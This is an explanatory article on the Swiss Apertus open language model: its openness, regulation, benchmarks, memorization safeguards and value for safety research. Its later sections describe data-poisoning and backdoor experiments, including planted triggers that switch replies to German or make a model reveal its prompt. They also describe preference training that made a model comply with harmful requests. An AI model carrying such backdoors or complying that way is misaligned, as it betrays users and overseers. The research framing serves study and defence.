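Reproducing the corpus exactly conflicts with respecting later opt-outs. A team that rebuilds it in 2028 can use the old opt-out list and train on text from sites that have since opted out, or use a new list and get a different corpus. The Apertus group faces the same choice over requests to delete personal data, which it now plans to handle by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. Each update moves the current pipeline further from the one that produced the published model,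 so exact reproduction requires the old filters to stay available.

The filter kept the pages of site owners who refused out of Apertus, but it did not stop other people from distributing those pages or training on them. The text is still in the original FineWeb, which anyone can download. However, its availability also lets researchers compare the corpus before and after filtering.

### Borrowed parts

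Some components of Apertus come from developers who don't disclose their own training data. The tokenizer is from the French AI company Mistral. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared it with those of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on 55 languages and chose it partly because it was the fairest, meaning that the number of tokens needed for the same content varied least between languages. They changed only 47 special tokens. Outsiders can use and inspect the tokenizer, but they can't rebuild its vocabulary because Mistral doesn't disclose the text it used to create it.

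The influence of other models on Apertus's values is more serious. The group wrote a public charter of principles for how its models should behave, and in 2025 used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge how well answers followed it. In version 1.5, a newer Qwen model is given the charter and an answer from Apertus, and generates feedback on how to improve the answer. Training then shifts Apertus toward the answer it would have produced if given that feedback.

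When Xu and colleagues used Apertus as the critic of its own answers, it followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% with Qwen as the critic. But it lost about 3% on mathematics, so they chose Qwen. The team skipped this stage for the larger model because its mathematics scores fell in early trials. After the release, they traced the fall to a mismatch in tokenizer settings.

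Version 1.5 borrows much more than its predecessor did. Its image and audio tokenizers come from other projects, and the team used Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax models to generate its own reasoning examples. For the preference data, 24 models answered prompts from Ai2's Olmo 3 release, and another Qwen model scored the answers.

None of the definitions disqualifies a model for relying on borrowed models. The borrowed models' weights are available, so other people can run the same judge, and the group published the instruction mixture and the scored answers. But a researcher who asks why Apertus tends to give one kind of answer may trace the tendency to a Qwen score and get no further. Xu and colleagues write that every claim in their report "can therefore be traced to released artifacts". That is largely true of their own work, but it is harder to trace how the borrowed models learned to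 score answers as they do.

### The verdict under each definition

| Standard | Apertus and Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Class I for completeness, if links and scripts can stand in for the corpus; the usage policy puts the openness of the weights in doubt |
| Open Source AI Definition | Passes on data, code and weights; may fail on the freedom to use the model for any purpose |
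| LLM360 | Close, but with scripts in place of the exact data and possibly not every checkpoint |
| European Open Source AI Index | Strong on data, weights and code; weaker in 2025 on publications and access |
| AI Act exemption | Probably qualifies |

Apertus's corpus fits the exception that White and colleagues make for very large datasets, but their objection to BLOOM's restrictions on use could also apply to Apertus. Such restrictions are also the main obstacle to Apertus meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. Few models meet that definition's data requirement as comfortably, since a skilled person could plausibly build a substantially equivalent system from what the Swiss group has published.

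LLM360's standard also includes logs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the logs from their main pretraining runs, and both technical reports describe what went wrong. For example, the team had to discard and restart the first run of the smaller 1.5 model, partly because the launch scripts had silently left out the English web, mathematics and code data.

The European Open Source AI Index's entry, *Apertus*, dates from 12 September 2025, about ten days after the launch. The graders' comments are favorable on ten of the 14 dimensions, including both kinds of training data, both sets of weights and the training code. The other four concerned things that did not exist yet: a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a package on the model-running tool Ollama, and a free or commercial service for using the model. At least three of these now exist. The technical report came out as a preprint, and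 ACL, a leading language-processing conference, accepted it in April 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. Public AI offers the new version through a chat site and a developer platform, as described in its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

The entry's comment on licenses mentions only Apache 2.0, although the criterion also covers data sources. Several of Apertus's datasets have other licenses, and two datasets added for version 1.5 are under Nvidia's custom terms, so a strict grader could give this dimension a lower score.

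### Apertus and the AI Act

The AI Act's exemption is easier to meet. The weights and architecture are public, and the European Commission allows proportionate limits on dangerous uses. The summary of training content is still compulsory, and an outside group's assessment of it was less favourable than the Index's. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The sections on public datasets and data processing received full marks. The summary lost marks mainly because the Swiss group had ticked a box saying it used crawlers but gave no details. The crawling may only have been image downloads from the original sites, which Xu and colleagues describe as "crawl-like traffic", but the group should have explained this in the summary.

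The exemption would disappear if Apertus crossed the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For the 2025 model:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 63% of the threshold. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but the true figure would have to be nearly 60% higher to reach the threshold. Apertus 1.5 70B, with 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.1 × 10^24, which is still well below it. A future model of the same size would reach the threshold at around 24 trillion tokens. K2 Horizon's mid-sized models have already trained on about 22 trillion, so the next Apertus could plausibly reach it.

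### How well the models perform

Before the main run, Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their training recipe against Ai2's. They saved the exact sequence of tokens from OLMo 2's data pipeline and trained models with Apertus's design on it for the first 20,000 steps. They matched OLMo 2's number of layers, batch size and learning-rate schedule. The 1B model reached OLMo 2's prediction error with 46% fewer tokens, and the 7B model with 30% fewer. The models did this despite Apertus's larger vocabulary, which tends to raise the measured error.

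The comparison is unusually well controlled because both designs were trained on the same text in the same order, which was possible only because Ai2 had published that text. But it covers only the first 40 billion tokens of training for the smaller model and the first 80 billion for the larger, out of trillions. The advantage was smaller at 7B than at 1B, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain at 70B.

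The finished models did not clearly beat OLMo 2. These are the 2025 scores for the largest base models, in percent:

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding (average of six tests) | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Factual knowledge | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages) | 57.0 | 50.6 |

OLMo 2 matched or beat Apertus on the first two rows with less than half as many parameters. OLMo 2 led on all four English tests included in the general average, and Apertus led on the two multilingual ones, by almost ten points on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect.

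Apertus 70B also scored only 1.7 points higher than Apertus 8B on that average, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspected that they had set the larger model's learning rate too low. Xu and colleagues later found that doubling it worked better, which supports this suspicion.

Version 1.5 has since improved on its predecessor on nearly every test, and its thinking mode raises the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. After reinforcement learning and preference training, but before the final training on the charter, the 8B model scored 89.6% on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. Xu and colleagues report that it follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, and that it leads fully open models of its size on knowledge and cultural questions.

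They make no such claim for the 70B model. It did only slightly better than the 8B on images and audio, which they attribute to its shortened training run and, again, the low learning rate. Both models are worse than other open models at reading text in images, probably because the image tokenizer discards fine detail. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads and some real uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit how well Apertus competes.

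### "First" and "leading"

Hernández-Cano and colleagues called Apertus 70B "the first fully open model to be trained at this scale", meaning 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The claim holds up when scale includes both numbers. It would not mean much for parameters alone, since LLM360 had already released K2 with 65 billion, and BLOOM is larger than either.

Apertus no longer has the most parameters of any fully open model, as K2 Horizon's largest has 375 billion, but Apertus 70B still took more computation to train. The largest K2 Horizon model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb as before, pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, a third of what Apertus 70B took in 2025. K2 Horizon's 32B model was trained on more text and took about 4.2 × 10^24, which is also less than Apertus 70B took.

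The 2025 report also called Apertus "the leading fully open LLM today". That was true for multilingual work but too broad otherwise, given OLMo 2 32B's scores in the group's own tables. The builders have since become more careful. In EPFL's July 2026 announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, they describe it as "one of the world's largest fully open language models", and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. By November the project's website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, claimed only that Apertus was competitive with top open models of equivalent size. The evidence supports a lead for the 8B model in the categories that Xu and colleagues name, but they no longer claim one for the 70B.

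## Does full openness help research on model behavior and safety?

Ai2 argues that open data and checkpoints let outside researchers find problems that would stay hidden in closed systems. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. To explain why a model behaves as it does, researchers need the data that produced the behavior.
2. Intermediate checkpoints show when the behavior arose.
3. With the code and data, researchers can change one thing, retrain and compare.
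4. What they learn this way also holds for the strongest closed models.

The evidence is best for retraining and thinnest for the step to closed models.

### Tracing a behavior to its data

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled better than the other, to shift a model toward the better ones. When Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B this way, the model began to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, though it still refused them without one. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated the cause in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

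Xiao and Aranguri recorded the numbers the model computes internally for its old refusals and its new harmful answers, and averaged the differences into a single direction. They computed the same difference for each of 378,000 preference pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the answer labeled better complied with an offensive request, while the one labeled worse refused.

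A high rank shows only a resemblance, so the researchers also retrained the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the labels cut them by 78%, with slightly worse performance in mathematics. Twenty other language models had written the answers, and leaving out the four worst contributors cut harmful responses by 84%.

In a second project, *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire forecast what models would learn from preference training before running it, mostly using Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. Goodfire found problems that few people would have thought to test for. For example, after training, models gave many more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. Goodfire could only partly undo this. Ai2 (2026) quotes Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, as saying that the open pipeline let them intervene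 on one component and measure the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints.

Pretraining data is much harder to trace because there is so much of it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, looked for the sources of Olmo 3's social reasoning, its ability to interpret people's feelings and intentions. They sampled 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents and estimated how much each had influenced the model's answers on four tests. Literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads had an unusually large influence on social reasoning, while technical and scientific writing had more influence on the other tests. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), the researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its social reasoning score fell further than when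 it unlearned random literary documents. Unlearning is a rougher test than retraining, because it alters a finished model instead of producing one that was never trained on the documents.

Researchers can answer some questions just by searching the training data or counting what appears in it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds phrases in a model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, although a match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase there. Ai2 reports that Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach used an earlier Olmo model and its training corpus to show that models have more trouble forgetting facts that appear more often in pretraining.

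But having the data doesn't guarantee an explanation. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples sampled from its own instruction data and studied seven behaviors that appeared, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples by several methods, including one based on Goodfire's, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

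For nearly every habit except refusal, removing random examples worked about as well as removing the ones the methods selected. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say it any less. Deleting all the bold type from the examples didn't reduce bold type in the answers. The same methods did work when Rosser and Lee planted a problem by mixing harmful financial advice with ordinary conversations. Removing the examples a language model had flagged cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

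Rosser and Lee used a low-cost approximation of Ai2's fine-tuning, so the full process might give different results. Still, their study shows that data is necessary for this kind of explanation but often not sufficient. The exception was refusal, which was also Goodfire's clearest success. These results are encouraging for safety research, but they provide little evidence about subtler behaviors.

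### Dating a behavior with checkpoints

Ai2 had published checkpoints from before and after preference training. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply between them, which led Xiao and Aranguri to search the preference data.

EleutherAI used Pythia's checkpoints early on to study memorization. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman and colleagues gave the models 32 tokens from a training document and checked whether they reproduced the next 32 exactly. They wanted to predict, before paying for the full training run, which passages a large model would memorize. Pythia's design let them compare partly trained checkpoints of the large model with smaller models that had finished training, and the checkpoints were better predictors.

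*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) extends the approach to poisoning, the planting of harmful or misleading text in training data. The researchers trained models of several sizes on a data mixture like OLMo's, added gibberish or text that switches language, and tested the models every 500 steps. A model's sensitivity to the poison depended on its size and how far its training had progressed, which a test of one finished model would not have shown. Because the researchers trained their own models, small studies of this kind need open data and code more than other developers' checkpoints. Ai2 built Olmicro for such work, but released it too recently for outside studies to have appeared.

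A test of successive checkpoints may also first detect a behavior well after the model acquired it. Rosser and Lee found that several behaviors that seemed to arise in fine-tuning were already present after mid-training. The mid-trained model rarely behaved like an assistant, so these behaviors seldom showed. When the researchers started its reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, much of the difference between it and the fine-tuned model disappeared.

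### Leaving tokens out to prevent recitation

Apertus includes one of the largest experiments of the third kind, in which researchers change the training and measure the result. Language models sometimes recite training data word for word, which creates copyright and privacy problems. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their goldfish loss is:

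L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token in a passage, and P is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that token given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it is masked, and |G| is the number of unmasked tokens. Masked tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model is never trained to predict them.

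Hernández-Cano and colleagues masked about 2% of tokens, or ten in a passage of 500. Suppose a model has memorized such a passage and gives each token it trained on a probability of 0.999. With the ordinary loss, it recites the whole passage with probability 0.999^500, about 61%. With the goldfish loss, it has to predict the ten masked tokens from its general knowledge of language. If it gets each one right half the time, the probability falls to 0.999^490 × 0.5^10, about 0.06%. After a wrong prediction, the model is also continuing from text it wasn't trained on, so it is more likely to drift from the original.

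The result depends heavily on how easy the masked tokens are to guess. If the model guessed each one correctly 95% of the time, it would still reproduce the whole passage 37% of the time. Hans and colleagues masked a third or a quarter of tokens in their main tests. When they masked only one in 32, about half of the models' first mistakes fell on a masked token, so masked tokens don't fully explain the first mistakes at low masking rates.

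Training must also mask the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model could learn from one copy the tokens masked in another. Apertus's training code therefore uses the 50 preceding tokens to decide whether to mask the next one, so identical passages have the same tokens masked.

### What Apertus remembered

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, in the pretraining data, with each passage appearing between 1 and 128 times. After training, they gave the models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. They measured overlap with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original. Unrelated Gutenberg texts score about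 0.18.

Both models stayed close to that baseline. These are the 70B model's average scores after 500-token prompts:

| Times the passage appeared in training | Always choosing the likeliest token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 |

The second column matters because a model that always chooses the most likely token tends to repeat itself, and that repetition alone could lower the overlap. With random sampling, the generated text was about as varied as the originals, and the overlap stayed low.

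The models largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, with scores of at least 0.7. All 22 came from classics that also appear many times in the web data, such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. Web copies often break lines differently, and a single extra token changes which tokens the code masks, so the models see in one copy tokens that are masked in another. They could plausibly reproduce copyrighted texts that circulate widely in slightly different forms, such as song lyrics, for the same reason.

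Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't report a full-scale Apertus model trained with the ordinary loss. The main 70B run took about 6 million GPU hours, so a second would have been very expensive. Passages the models never saw provide a control for repetition, but not for the loss. The evidence on the loss comes from *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which covers Llama-style models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on 83 billion tokens. The 8B model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages it had seen 128 times, while the 8B model trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

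That is a large effect, but the 70B Apertus model's first set of planted passages was spread over about 9 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the Llama-style models trained on. The model had much more time to forget the passages between repetitions, so dilution may account for some of the low scores. However, among the passages that Apertus recalled best, it recalled those from earlier in training better than later ones. This is evidence against that explanation, although the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The goldfish loss probably helped at 70B, but the size of its effect can't be determined without a control.

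### Planted poison and filtered data

The Swiss group also added harmless poisoned data, only during pretraining. Some documents state false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each falsehood. In 50 made-up conversations, each included twice, a user asks a question in English followed by a nonsense string and the assistant replies in German. The group published all of this data, so outsiders can test whether the models learned the false facts and the switch to German, and whether either survived post-training. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models also trained with harmless triggers. All three sizes learned the triggers, even though each poisoned example appeared only once, and the larger models responded more reliably.

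*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did not have to train a control model because it used Ai2's open release of OLMo 2 1B. It retrained the model with many experiments in the same run and compared the result with Ai2's original, which had never seen the data planted for the experiments. Two of the experiments were backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. One disrupted the model's answers and the other made it reveal its prompt, and both worked only in the retrained model.

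*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, applied this kind of comparison to dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9B models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on tests of that subject but just as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times what earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection for a model with a search tool.

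### Whether the findings hold for closed models

Fully open models are much weaker than the best closed systems. In 2025 Apertus 70B trailed even open-weight models of similar size, scoring 30.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems against 67.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. Version 1.5 is better, but researchers still can't use Apertus or OLMo to study behavior that appears only in far more capable models.

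Some findings have been repeated in other models. The harmful compliance that Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2 7B was stronger in the 32B version. Goodfire later trained Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on open preference data and found a similar loss of safety. Memorization also occurs in closed models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who extracted training text word for word from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

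Other findings from one open model have not held even in other open models. Ordinary Llama-style models recited training text most when the prompt began with the first tokens of the training window, and much less when it began further in. Apertus, which was trained with a different loss, didn't follow this pattern. The effect of poisoned data also varies with model size and training progress, so a rate measured in a 1B model is a poor guide to the rate in a model many times larger.

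Methods developed on open models are more likely to transfer to closed models than numerical results are. A closed developer could rank its own preference data as Goodfire did, and Goodfire sells software for this. But without the closed model's data, outsiders can't check whether the results would be the same. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for common mechanisms, such as memorization and mislabeled preference data, but mostly untested for the behaviors of the most capable systems.

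### When weights are enough

Much safety research needs only the weights. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, on number sequences that carried a hidden habit of answering in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. In one version, 15,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, while 30,000 produced the habit in 34% to 46% of responses. Adding clean data could make smaller numbers of poisoned examples take effect. The researchers made the poisoned examples themselves, so they didn't need Google's training data.

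Goodfire's Llama experiments are a mixed case, since they combined open weights with a public preference dataset. They needed openness about only one stage of training and could be done without Meta's pretraining corpus.

Researchers need more than open weights to explain a behavior that nobody deliberately trained into a model. A team working with Gemma can show that its own training examples cause a habit, but it can't check whether the pretraining data already contained similar text, or find the origin of a habit that Google's training produced by accident. Full openness is most useful for these questions, which matter for safety because developers rarely cause failures in their own models on purpose.

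### Misuse and what openness adds to it

A developer can't recall weights after people have downloaded them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that further training can undo a model's safeguards, so they filtered the pretraining data and left resistance to jailbreaks to whoever deploys the model. Their toxicity filter removed the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages, but it targeted bigotry, violence and abuse rather than dangerous expertise, so it differs from the protection that O'Brien and colleagues tested. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests where lower scores are better, Apertus 70B scored 31.9, against 22.5 for OLMo 2 32B and 38.8 for Llama 3.3 70B.

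Most of this risk comes from the weights, so ordinary open-weight models pose it too. Someone looking for a model to misuse has little reason to choose Apertus while stronger open-weight models are available, though that could change if fully open models catch up.

Publishing the data adds a smaller risk. Most of the text is already on the web, but a list of what a safety filter removed could lead people to the most dangerous documents. Knowing a developer's sources also helps attackers decide where to plant poisoned text for the next model, although it helps defenders search for that text too. Training code makes it easier to build a version without safeguards, but doing so still requires paying for computing power.

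Publishing checkpoints adds little misuse risk if the developer has already released the base model, which has not had safety training. The risk is greater when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge late in training, because an earlier checkpoint will still contain it. A developer who plans to publish checkpoints should therefore filter out dangerous material before pretraining.
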